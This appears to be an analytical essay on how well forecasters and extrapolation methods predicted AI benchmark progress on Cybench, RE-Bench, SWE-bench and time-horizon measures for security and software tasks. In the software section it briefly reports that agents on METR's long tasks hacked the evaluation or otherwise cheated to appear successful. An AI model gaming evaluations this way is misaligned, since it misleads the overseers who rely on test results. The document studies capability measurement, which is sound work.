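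Her probabilities imply that AI should manage about five of the ten tasks by the end of December. At an even pace, it would have managed three by 13 August, about 60% of the way through the period. She counted two clear successes: completing a Pokémon game and solving every problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. A simple visual novel was probably achievable too. She was less sure about a publishable mathematics paper, because AI had found new proofs but might not explain them well enough. The total is between two and four, and her estimate of 30% to 50% depends heavily on the doubtful cases.

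The differences between fields are clearer than the overall pace. AI progress in mathematics was well ahead of Cotra's predictions, while progress in organising events and making videos roughly matched them. No AI system had come close to planning a wedding for 100 guests. Cotra points out that she chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI.

### Panels of experts and superforecasters

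The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly collects forecasts from AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions). Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the Institute asked them about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a benchmark of difficult programming problems that it considers a useful indicator of AI's potential to improve AI. The median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that, soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problems from the third quarter of 2025.

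The benchmark's problems change over time, so later models could score lower on a harder set, which makes the score a less reliable sign of ability. The forecast for 2026 will still be too low, because the Institute says the question will resolve to at least 33%. A reader's comment under the article adds that the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best models at the time of the survey had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems.

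The experts' forecast of 14% corresponds to about two of the 15 problems, three fewer than GPT-5.2 solved. They expected a log-odds gain of about 0.8 over the baseline of one solved problem, but the actual gain was about 1.9. The survey's median respondent similarly expected about half of the actual gain on Cybench. The LEAP figures are sensitive to single problems, however. If the earlier models had each solved two problems instead of one, the actual gain would have been only 1.2.

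The forecasts also varied widely around the median. A quarter of the superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% by 2030.

The Institute's older Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament produced similar underestimates. In 2022, it gathered forecasts from 169 domain experts and superforecasters on threats to humanity and related trends. When the Institute reviewed the forecasts, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes. Four of these concerned AI performance: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects), QuALITY (reading comprehension of long texts) and a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The table, based on the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, shows how likely each group considered the results that AI systems later achieved.

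| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts look more accurate than the superforecasters on AI, but they were less accurate on climate technology because they were more optimistic. They expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. The experts also predicted a larger fall in the price of green hydrogen, and the actual price was higher than either group expected. Across all the questions that had resolved, the two groups were about equally accurate. The experts' advantage on AI may therefore reflect a general expectation that technology will advance quickly, which turned out to be right for AI.

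Superforecasters sometimes expect more of AI than experts do. In a 2026 LEAP survey on when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success, the median superforecaster chose 2028 and the median expert chose 2030, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

The tournament's results are also a reason not to judge Kokotajlo or Larsen too harshly against the 2025 survey's median. The median of the participants' forecasts was roughly one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. Individual participants did no better than two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Those rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events or quantities that change slowly. Predicting no change would have done badly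 on the AI benchmarks, where scores rose far more than participants expected.

### Whether optimism about research tasks is general

Only a fairly small group seems to have been too optimistic about RE-Bench. The wider community that answered the 2025 survey also expected human-level AI early, but its median forecast for the benchmark was very accurate. Respondents who expected human-level AI sooner did about as well overall as the rest.

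Beliefs about the long run may be a poor guide to short-run forecasts because people can disagree about what benchmarks measure. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize who has argued that human-level AI is decades away. Someone with Erdil's view can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still doubt that high scores bring human-level AI much closer. In the tournament, too, participants' short-run accuracy was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of long-term risks.

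LEAP's forecast for hard programming problems was too low, which is further evidence against a general tendency to overestimate AI on research-related work. This evidence is indirect because competitive programming differs from open-ended machine-learning research, and the Institute's reviews contain no forecasts for RE-Bench or Cybench. Cotra's record suggests that a forecaster's optimism is not fixed. Her forecasts were too high on most benchmarks and then, within about a year, too low on software tasks, because progress sped up and she had relied on a slower trend.

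The 2026 edition of the survey will add another year of results but may not repeat the comparison between security and research. It closed on 25 January 2026 and covers benchmark scores, company revenues, uplift and public opinion. AI Futures Project says that none of the survey's benchmarks except coding time horizons existed when the group wrote *AI 2027*. Cybench and RE-Bench already existed then, which suggests that the new survey includes neither. AI Digest published an interim comparison for the 2025 edition in May, but no equivalent for 2026 appears to have come out by early October.

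## Statistical models that extrapolate benchmark scores

Researchers can also forecast AI performance by fitting a curve to past benchmark scores and extending it to a future date. Pimpale and colleagues did this for Cybench and RE-Bench in February 2025, a few weeks after the AI Digest survey closed. Their forecasts for January 2026 were far too low on both benchmarks, so the survey's contrast between security and research tasks does not simply apply to this method.

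### Earlier methods

Most early attempts to predict benchmark scores started from training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. According to Pimpale and colleagues, David Owen found in 2024 that compute predicts a model's overall score on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, but not its score on individual tasks. In the same year, Yangjun Ruan and colleagues found that one number, calculated from a model's results on several benchmarks, accounts for about 80% of the variation between models and helps predict their performance on other tasks.

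Neither method can easily forecast the best Cybench score a year ahead. Owen's method requires the training compute of the newest models, which developers rarely publish. Ruan's requires test results from a model family to make predictions about that family, and it predicts average performance, not the best. Pimpale and colleagues also used a single measure of general capability, but they predicted it from models' release dates.

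### How the two-step method works

The method begins with a straight line from release date to general capability:

z = cx + d

Here x is a model's release date, z is its general capability, and c and d are constants. Pimpale and colleagues fit the line only to frontier models, those that no earlier model outperformed, so c is the rate at which the best available capability rises.

An S-curve then converts capability into a score on a particular benchmark:

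y = σ(ez + f)

Here σ is the S-shaped function introduced earlier, and e and f are two more constants. Pimpale and colleagues fit the curve to every model they have scores for, including weak ones. They assume that equally capable models get the same score, whether or not they were the best available at the time.

Substituting the line into the S-curve gives

y = σ(ecx + ed + f)

so the log-odds rise by e × c every year. An S-curve fitted directly to release dates also assumes a steady rise, but going through capability brings in more data. Few models had Cybench or RE-Bench scores in early 2025, but many had capability ratings. Those ratings determine the pace of progress, and the scarce benchmark scores only have to show how the benchmark responds to capability.

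Pimpale and colleagues tried two measures of capability. One is the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where users see answers from two models and choose the one they prefer. As in chess, a model gains points by winning, and it gains more by beating a highly rated opponent. On the standard Elo scale, the chance that a user prefers model A to model B is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

where R_A and R_B are the two ratings. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a rating of 1284, and Claude 3 Sonnet, from February of that year, had 1201. With a gap of 83 points, users should prefer the newer model about 62% of the time. On Cybench, the newer model solved eight tasks and the older one solved one, so a modest difference in users' preferences can go with a large difference in security skills.

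The other measure is the first principal component of benchmark scores, or PC-1. It is calculated from a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. PC-1 is the weighted sum of the columns that captures the most variation between models. A model that does well on most of the benchmarks gets a high value.

PC-1 stops distinguishing between models once they reach the top of all its benchmarks, and calculating it requires a score for every model on every benchmark. Elo ratings have no maximum, but they are meaningful only relative to the other models in the pool, which changes with each new release. The two measures agree fairly well, with one accounting for 74% of the variation in the other.

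### The backtest

Pimpale and colleagues compared six methods on past data. Each method started from either release date or training compute and combined it with Elo, PC-1 or no capability measure. They used 38 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models. The leaderboard covers six benchmarks, including GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and the hardest problems from MATH.

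They sorted the models by release date into four groups of about equal size. They fitted each method to the oldest group and predicted the scores of the next, then fitted it to the two oldest groups and predicted the third, and so on. The table gives the root-mean-square error (the square root of the average squared error) for frontier models. Scores run from 0 to 1, so an error of 0.1 is about ten percentage points. Large misses count for more than small ones in this measure.

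| Capability measure | Starting from training compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Elo | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| PC-1 | 0.105 | 0.082 |

The most accurate method used release date to predict PC-1, then PC-1 to predict the benchmark score, with an error of 0.082. Using Elo instead of PC-1 gave an error of 0.095, and using release date alone gave 0.125.

Release date predicts scores well here only because the table covers just the best models. When Pimpale and colleagues predicted the scores of all models, release date alone had an error of 0.146, compared with 0.102 for compute, 0.080 for Elo and 0.068 for PC-1. Developers release weak models alongside strong ones, so release date predicts the best available model's score reasonably well but is much less informative about any individual model.

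Pimpale and colleagues chose Elo for their forecasts because almost every public frontier model had an Elo rating, while many lacked some of the benchmark scores that PC-1 requires. PC-1 did better in the backtest by 0.013, a little over one percentage point. They started from release date because developers had mostly stopped disclosing training compute, which remains a problem. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, found no compute figure for 19 of 27 closed systems, including every closed release from 2026 in the sample.

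The backtest is only limited evidence that the forecasts for Cybench and RE-Bench are accurate. Its six benchmarks test written answers, whereas Cybench and RE-Bench test agents on tasks that take many steps. Some test periods lasted only two months, while the forecasts for January 2026 reached about a year beyond the newest model in the data. Few models were at the frontier in any period, so the errors are noisy.

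Some leaderboard scores also look wrong. Qwen2.5-72B had the highest Elo rating of the 38 models but scored 1% on the hard mathematics problems, compared with 38% for its predecessor. A problem with how the test read the model's answers seems more likely than such a large loss of ability.

### Forecasts for January 2026

Pimpale and colleagues ran 17 models on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench using a simple scaffold. The scaffold gave each model a command shell, a Python shell and a file editor, and stopped after 50 messages or 2 million tokens (fragments of words). Their low-elicitation forecasts use only these scores, while their high-elicitation forecasts add scores from public leaderboards, where other teams had put more effort into scaffolds. For RE-Bench they had only METR's scores for eight models, so they made a single, low-elicitation forecast.

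The table compares the forecasts with the results that Epoch AI gives for the end of 2025. Each error is the log-odds of the forecast minus the log-odds of the result, calculated from the published figures with a ceiling of 1.67 for RE-Bench.

| Benchmark | Elicitation | Forecast | Result | Error in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Low | 55% | 82% | −1.32 |
| Cybench | High | 66% | 82% | −0.85 |
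| RE-Bench | Low | 0.73 | 1.13 | −0.99 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Low | 54% | 80.9% | −1.28 |
| SWE-bench Verified | High | 87% | 80.9% | +0.46 |

With low elicitation, the method's forecasts were too low by 1.32 on Cybench and 0.99 on RE-Bench, a difference of 0.33. The errors of the survey's median forecasts on the two benchmarks differed by 0.95. With high elicitation, the method's forecast was slightly closer to the result on Cybench than on RE-Bench. This comparison depends on the ceiling, because the RE-Bench error shrinks to 0.82 with the ceiling of 2.0 that Binksmith and colleagues estimated.

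On Cybench, the survey's median forecast of 62% falls between the method's two forecasts. The respondents and the method disagreed mainly about RE-Bench, where the respondents' median was 1.1 and the method's forecast was 0.73. An explanation of the survey's results therefore has to cover its accurate forecast on RE-Bench as well as its inaccurate one on Cybench. Part of the gap on RE-Bench arose because respondents saw a baseline score of 0.61, while the best score in the method's data was 0.51.

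Unlike the survey's respondents, the method also correctly predicted faster progress on Cybench than on RE-Bench. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best scores in the method's data, 20% on Cybench and 0.51 on RE-Bench. The table shows the gains from those scores in log-odds.

| Benchmark | Forecast gain (low elicitation) | Actual gain | Share of the gain forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
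| Cybench | 1.59 | 2.90 | 55% |
| RE-Bench | 0.57 | 1.56 | 36% |

The earlier scores already pointed in this direction. Between Claude 3 Sonnet and the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the log-odds rose by 2.28 on Cybench and 1.47 on RE-Bench. The method predicted a smaller share of the gain on research tasks than on security tasks, which is the opposite of the survey's result.

### When Cybench passed 90%

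Pimpale and colleagues also forecast when Cybench scores would reach 90%. Their best guess was December 2026 with high elicitation (95% interval April 2026 to April 2029) and June 2027 with low elicitation.

The first published score above 90% appears to be in Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. (A system card is a developer's published report on tests of its model.) The model solved 93% of the tasks on average in single attempts. This score came about ten months before the forecast's best guess and two months before its interval began. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a less capable model, reached 90% soon afterwards, according to Anthropic.

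Anthropic ran only 37 of Cybench's 40 tasks, and Opus 4.6's score would have been 86% if it had failed the other three. It solved each of the 37 at least once in 30 attempts, so by that measure it would score 92.5% on the full benchmark even if it failed the rest. The choice of tasks also affects earlier scores, since the same system card gives Claude Opus 4.5 a score of 79%, not the 82% that decided the survey question. These differences illustrate Costa's argument that a dated forecast is a claim about a particular version of a benchmark and a particular way of testing.

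None of this would make the forecast accurate, however. Interpolating between the high-elicitation forecast's values for January and December 2026 gives 86% only around September.

For RE-Bench, the best guess was that scores would reach 1, the level of the reference solution, around December 2026. Gemini 3 Pro had already exceeded that score by the end of 2025. The 95% interval, from August 2025 to May 2033, probably included the actual date, but an interval of nearly eight years is of little practical use.

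Pimpale and colleagues calculated these intervals by bootstrapping. They created 10,000 artificial datasets by drawing models at random from the real one, with some models appearing more than once and others not at all. They refitted the curves to each dataset and recorded the date when the curves reached the target. The spread of dates shows how much the forecast depends on which models happened to be in the data. It does not account for the possibility that progress will speed up, because every refitted curve assumes a constant pace.

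This also helps explain why the intervals extend further toward late dates than early ones. The time needed to reach a target is the remaining distance in log-odds divided by the annual gain. If the distance is 2 and the gain is 1 a year, the wait is two years. Raising the gain by half shortens the wait by eight months, while cutting it by half lengthens the wait by two years. The intervals therefore left little room for early arrival, and the target score on Cybench was reached early.

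### Why the forecasts were too low

Pimpale and colleagues warned that their forecasts might be too conservative. The main reason they gave was the arrival of reasoning models, beginning with OpenAI's o1 in September 2024. Almost all the models in their data came from an earlier period, when progress depended mainly on larger initial training runs.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) offer a way to check this explanation in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combined 38 benchmarks into one scale of general capability and tested what a forecaster would have predicted in September 2024. A straight line through the earlier frontier models would have slightly underestimated progress over the following year. Every model that advanced the frontier after that September was a reasoning model.

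The timing of the acceleration fits less well with reasoning models as the cause. Ho and colleagues' best estimate is that progress sped up in April 2024, several months before o1. The pace rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year, a factor of 1.95. Reasoning models may have sustained a faster pace that began for other reasons, or the estimated date may be imprecise. The evidence for a sudden change is also fairly weak, because the same method detected an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that contained none.

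A doubling of the pace would nevertheless account for most of the low-elicitation errors. The method's own forecasts imply annual log-odds gains of about 1.41 on Cybench, 0.71 on RE-Bench and 1.02 on SWE-bench Verified. Doubling the pace throughout 2025 means adding one more year's gain to each forecast for January 2026:

| Benchmark | Original forecast | Forecast with doubled pace | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
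| Cybench | 55% | 83% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.02 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 76% | 80.9% |

This calculation is rough because it takes the size of the acceleration from a different scale, and because some of the faster progress of 2024 was already in the data. But it shows that one general acceleration could have produced large errors on all three benchmarks, without any surprise specific to security. It does not separate the effect of better models from that of better elicitation, because the forecasts assume a simple scaffold, while the results are the best that anyone reported.

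Pimpale and colleagues gave weak elicitation as the second reason. They noted that few teams had yet worked on elicitation for Cybench, so the public scores may have understated what 2024 models could do. Their low- and high-elicitation forecasts for Cybench differ by 0.46 in log-odds, about a third of the low-elicitation forecast's error. The high-elicitation forecast was still 16 points too low.

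Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82% without an elaborate scaffold, though. According to Anthropic's system card, the model had a code editor, a terminal and a version of Linux with standard security tools, and the score is an average over single attempts. Pimpale and colleagues gave their models similar basic tools. A larger budget for each attempt or the specialised security software may explain some of the remaining difference.

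At the end of 2024, the best RE-Bench score in the method's data was 0.51, but a version of the same model had reached 0.61 by making many short attempts. Adding this difference, 0.27 in log-odds, to the forecast raises it from 0.73 to about 0.84 and removes roughly a quarter of the error.

Allowing for strong elicitation can also make a forecast too high, as it did for SWE-bench Verified. Adding the leaderboard scores raised the forecast from 54% to 87%, six points above the actual result and close to the survey's median of 88%. The leaderboard entries used different scaffolds. If the newest models also had the best scaffolds, improvements in scaffolds would have made the models seem to improve faster than they did.

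The small number of models with RE-Bench scores is a less convincing explanation for the direction of the error. A forecast based on only eight models is imprecise, but it could as easily be too high as too low. In this case, one model probably did pull the forecast down. OpenAI's o1 had by far the highest Elo rating of the eight, 1335, but it scored 0.47 on RE-Bench, lower than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had an Elo rating of 1284.

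A straight-line fit of log-odds to Elo gives a rough estimate of how much this mattered. Without o1, the slope is about a quarter steeper, and the forecast for January 2026 rises from 0.73 to roughly 0.87, still well short of 1.13. The exact figure is uncertain because Pimpale and colleagues may have fitted their curve somewhat differently, but one model out of eight could move the forecast by more than 0.1. Their table has no Cybench score for o1, so o1 could not have had the same effect on the Cybench forecast.

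The Cybench data had a different weakness. None of the models that Pimpale and colleagues ran scored above 20%, so they had to infer the middle and top of the S-curve from its lower end. Many curves fit such data almost equally well but diverge at higher scores. A single task also has a large effect on the log-odds at the lower end, where solving two tasks instead of one raises them by 0.72, about as much as solving 27 instead of 20.

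Elo may itself be a poor guide to how well a model works as an agent. Chatbot Arena's users judge answers in a conversation, which need not reflect a model's ability to use tools or recover from mistakes over a long task. GPT-4o and the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet illustrate the problem, because their ratings differ by one point:

| Model | Elo | Cybench | RE-Bench | SWE-bench Verified |
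|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1285 | 12.5% | 0.36 | 21% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1284 | 20% | 0.51 | 33% |

If developers put more of their effort into training agents during 2025, scores on these benchmarks could have risen faster than Elo ratings would suggest. The comparison between two models is consistent with this explanation, but it cannot show how much this shift contributed to the forecast errors.

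### Later methods

The capability scale that Ho and colleagues built avoids some of these problems. It does not depend on users' preferences, and it does not require every model to have a score on every benchmark. Their formula for the score of a model m on a benchmark b is

score = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

where C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b sets how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. As a made-up example, take a benchmark with a slope of 4 and a model that scores 50% on it. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year. A model with that much more capability has log-odds of 4 × 0.55 = 2.2 and scores 90%.

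Ho and colleagues estimated all these values together from 1,324 scores of 179 models. Only the difference between capability and difficulty affects a score, so the scale has no natural zero. They set zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning. GPT-4's estimated capability is 1.60 and GPT-5's is 2.65.

An easy benchmark can distinguish between weak models and a hard one between strong models, so the combined scale covers a much longer period than any single benchmark. The estimates don't use release dates, yet the estimated capability of the best models rises roughly in a straight line over time. This supports the use of a straight line in the two-step method, apart from the change of pace in 2024.

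The S-curve assumption also has some independent support, though from too few systems to be conclusive. Costa compared the scores of six systems on MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. Scores were lower on MMLU-Pro by roughly the same amount for each system when measured in log-odds, but not when measured in percentage points.

The newer method still has trouble with difficult benchmarks that have few high scores, as Cybench did at the end of 2024. Ho and colleagues think it probably overestimates the difficulty of these benchmarks, because most of the data comes from the flat lower end of the S-curve. Its forecasts of their scores would then be too low. Ho and colleagues tested the method's forecasts on general capability, so their backtest does not show that it would have predicted Cybench or RE-Bench more accurately.

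It also describes each model with a single number. Ho and colleagues found that this underestimated Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified and overestimated Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. They cite Greg Burnham, who found a second pattern in much the same data and called it "Claudiness", meaning strong coding combined with weak vision and mathematics. A forecaster could add this second dimension, but would then have to predict which skills developers will emphasise.

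*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) accounts for changes of pace by dividing capability into component technologies, such as reasoning, and giving each its own S-curve. A new technology can speed up progress until its contribution levels off. The S-curve fits past results best of the three types of curve the paper compares, and it predicts that capabilities will soon plateau unless there is another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning.

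The paper measures how well the curves fit the data they were built from, which is a much easier test than predicting later results. Its approach could capture the effect of reasoning models once they had appeared, but a forecaster in early 2025 would still have had to guess how large that effect would become.

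## Trends in the length of tasks AI can complete

A time horizon measures a model's ability by the length of task it can complete. Task length has no upper limit in principle, so forecasters who extrapolate a time horizon do not have to guess where an S-shaped curve will flatten, as they do with a benchmark score. Time horizons also put security and software work on the same scale of hours. Published estimates up to early 2026 show no faster growth on security tasks than on software tasks, so they do not explain why forecasters underestimated AI performance on Cybench but not on RE-Bench.

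### How testers estimate a time horizon

METR developed the method for software tasks, and other groups have since applied it to security. Testers assemble tasks that range from very short to very long. They find out how long a skilled person needs for each, either by timing people or by asking experts for an estimate. They then run a model on every task, record how often it succeeds and fit an S-shaped curve to the results:

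ln(p / (1 − p)) = β × log₂(h / t)

Here t is the task's length, measured as the time a human takes to complete it; p is the model's chance of success; and h is the task length at which that chance is 50%. Because the formula uses the logarithm of time, the log-odds of success fall by a constant β each time the task length doubles, whether from five minutes to ten or from five hours to ten.

A hypothetical model might have a 50% horizon of four hours and odds of success that halve each time task length doubles (β = 0.69).

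| Human time | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 2 hours | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 4 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 8 hours | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 16 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |

This model has a 50% horizon of four hours and an 80% horizon of one hour. If its odds of success fell more steeply, to a quarter with each doubling of task length, the 80% horizon would be two hours for the same 50% horizon. A horizon is therefore hard to interpret without its success rate.

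The hours refer to how long people take to do the task, and the model may finish much faster or slower. Human time is also an imperfect measure of how difficult a task is for a model, since models fail at some tasks that take people little time and easily complete others that people find hard.

Testers plot the horizons of the best models against their release dates and fit an exponential curve. A forecaster can then use the curve's doubling time to extend it, as Cotra did for her 24-hour forecast. Small differences in the doubling time can change the forecast considerably, as the table shows for a starting horizon of one hour.

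| Months ahead | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 8 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.8 hours | 1.7 hours |
| 12 | 8 hours | 2.8 hours |
| 24 | 64 hours | 8 hours |

After a year, the two forecasts differ by a factor of 2.8, or one and a half doublings. For the made-up model above, that is a difference of 1.04 in log-odds, enough to raise its chance of completing a given task from 62% to 82%. These percentages match the survey's median forecast for Cybench and the actual result, but only by coincidence. The slope is invented, and the score on a whole benchmark would change less because its tasks vary widely in length. The example still shows that a forecaster can miss by many percentage points just by misjudging the pace of progress.

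### Security tasks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, estimated in November 2025 that the length of cybersecurity tasks AI can complete was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, counting from the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026). AISI considers it unclear whether these results mark a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

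The horizon grows by a factor of 2.8 in a year if it doubles every 8 months, and by a factor of 5.9 if it doubles every 4.7 months. A forecaster who used the November estimate would have expected less than half the growth implied by the estimate three months later. The revision may be partly due to the choice of starting date, since a fit that begins in late 2024 leaves out any slower progress before then.

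AISI's tasks are self-contained exercises in skills such as reverse engineering and web exploitation. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of them and used expert estimates for the rest. Each model gets 2.5 million tokens per task. Under these conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes.

If Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, lay on the February trend, the best models should have reached tasks of roughly 45 minutes by the spring of 2026. But Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at all six of the suite's tasks that take people eight hours or more. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and on the sixth once the testers removed the token limit.

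Such results make the horizon hard to estimate. The curve's position depends on where a model begins to fail, so if a model never fails on the longest tasks, its horizon could be anywhere beyond them. AISI's longest task takes 12 hours, and the institute has only a few human timings for its six longest tasks. Without the token limit, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a horizon.

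The fixed budget makes old and new models comparable, but it probably makes progress look slower than it is. AISI finds that recent models benefit most from larger budgets, so the limit holds them back more than older ones. The number of models is less of a concern for the February estimate, because leaving out any single model still gives a doubling time of 4.1 to 5.0 months.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* combines about fifteen other security benchmarks into an index, which also shows a jump. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the index's straight-line trend since early 2025, and GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Most of these benchmarks test how well a model can construct exploits, so the index doesn't cover everything an attacker has to do.

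#### The Lyptus estimates

Two studies from outside government can be used to check AISI's doubling time. The first, a mid-2025 research note titled *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025), applied METR's method to five security benchmarks and found a 50% horizon of 6 minutes and a doubling time of about five months.

The 6-minute figure is probably too low, because Peters estimated the length of other competition tasks mainly from Cybench's first-solve times, which are the fastest teams' times. He agreed with a reader that this could help explain why his horizons were so far below METR's for software. If an ordinary expert needed three times as long as those teams on every task, every horizon would triple and the doubling time would stay the same. The doubling time would change only if that ratio differed between long and short tasks.

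Peters (2025) listed other weaknesses of his note that November in *Extending cyber task horizons*. He had given models one attempt per task and relied heavily on AI assistance to estimate how long the tasks would take humans. All his longer tasks came from capture-the-flag competitions.

Lyptus Research, an AI safety organisation, published a larger study in 2026 that avoided some of these weaknesses. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 452*, lists the seven benchmarks it drew on. They include Cybench, but also CVE-Bench and CyberGym, which use real software vulnerabilities. The study covered 291 tasks, and ten offensive security professionals helped to calibrate the time estimates.

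Lyptus found that horizons had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. Horizons rose from about 30 seconds for GPT-2 to 3.1 hours for GPT-5.3 Codex and 3.2 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, all at 50% success. The two newest models lay above both trend lines, as Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 later did in AISI's tests.

The two studies agree much more closely on how fast task length is growing than on how long a task AI can complete at a given date. Projecting back from 3.1 hours in February 2026, at one doubling every 5.7 months, gives about 70 minutes for June 2025, more than ten times Peters's figure. This overstates the gap somewhat, because the newest models were ahead of the trend. Even so, most of the difference must come from the tasks, time estimates and testing conditions, so combining the two sets of results into one series would show a large jump in ability that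 did not occur.

The token budget makes a large difference. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when its budget rose from two million tokens to ten million. That increase equals ten months of progress at the recent pace Lyptus measured. Some of the gain may come from a second try, because the researchers repeated only the tasks that the model had failed, according to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, an unofficial online summary of the study.

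#### Simulated networks

As well as individual tasks, AISI tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model must break into over many steps. In its May results, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, a 32-step corporate attack, in six of ten attempts. It also completed, in three of ten attempts, Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before, including the earlier version of Mythos Preview. A trend based on one release date and one level of ability for each model misses improvements between versions of the same model.

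On 1 December 2026, AISI announced results from a harder test called Zero Energy, which took five months to build. It is a well-defended imitation of a research company's network, with no deliberately planted route for an attacker. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run took GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours.

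Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, indicated to Sky News that AISI had not expected any model to solve Zero Energy until 2027 (Metro Libre, *Dos modelos de OpenAI superan exigente prueba de seguridad informática*). A model solved it the first time AISI used the test. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as seeing no evidence that the acceleration since April will slow down.

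The published results for Zero Energy don't include human completion times, so they can't be placed on the task-length scale or used to estimate a new doubling time. The conditions also favoured the models, which faced automated protection but no human defenders. A configuration error in the network's router let them reach protected systems more easily than AISI had intended. However, a larger budget or better tools might have improved their performance.

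### Software tasks

METR's estimate of how quickly the length of software tasks AI can complete is growing depends heavily on the starting year. Its January 2026 update, *Time Horizon 1.1*, put the doubling time of this length, or time horizon, at 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. If these trends continued for a year, they would multiply the horizon by 3.6, 6.9 and 17, respectively. In March, METR corrected its method, which lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

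The newest models are close to the limit of what METR can measure. When METR added Mythos Preview in May, it estimated the model's 50% horizon at 16 hours or more and warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Estimates below that limit are also very uncertain. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 spans more than three and a half doublings, or over a year of progress at the recent pace. Cotra's forecast of 24 hours for the end of 2026 is above the limit, so METR would need to add longer tasks to check it reliably.

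Long tasks also give agents more opportunity to cheat. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, describes some apparently successful runs on long tasks in which the agent had hacked the evaluation or otherwise cheated. A tester who counts these runs as successes will overestimate the horizon.

The table sets METR's estimates beside those for security.

| Estimate | Tasks | Success rate | Period | Doubling time |
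|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyptus, from Clark | Security | 50% | Since 2024 | 5.7 months |
| METR, January 2026 | Software | 50% | Since 2024 | 2.9 months |
| AISI, February 2026 | Security | 80% | Since late 2024 | 4.7 months |
| METR's data, fitted by AISI | Software | 80% | Since late 2024 | 4.2 months |

The two estimates at 80% success are the most comparable because AISI made both and they start at about the same time. Neither includes Mythos Preview. They differ only slightly, at 4.7 and 4.2 months, and 4.2 is within the range AISI gets when it leaves out one model at a time. The estimates at 50% success differ more, with software improving faster, but they come from different groups with different token budgets, and the METR figure predates its correction. Replacing it with the 118 days from Cotra's calculation gives 3.9 months, which is still faster than Lyptus's figure for security.

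So horizons on security tasks were growing no faster than on software tasks while Cybench scores rose far beyond the survey's forecast. This weakens the idea that AI made unusual progress in security in 2025, but doesn't rule it out. METR's software tasks differ from the open-ended research problems in RE-Bench, and a doubling of task length doesn't necessarily raise Cybench and RE-Bench scores by the same amount.

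Including Mythos Preview shortens AISI's estimate of the doubling time in METR's data only slightly, from 4.2 to 4 months, but the model far exceeded AISI's trend for cybersecurity tasks. The length of tasks AI can complete may therefore have grown faster in cybersecurity than in METR's data in 2026. The comparison is uncertain because the model was at or near the limit of what both sets of tasks can measure.

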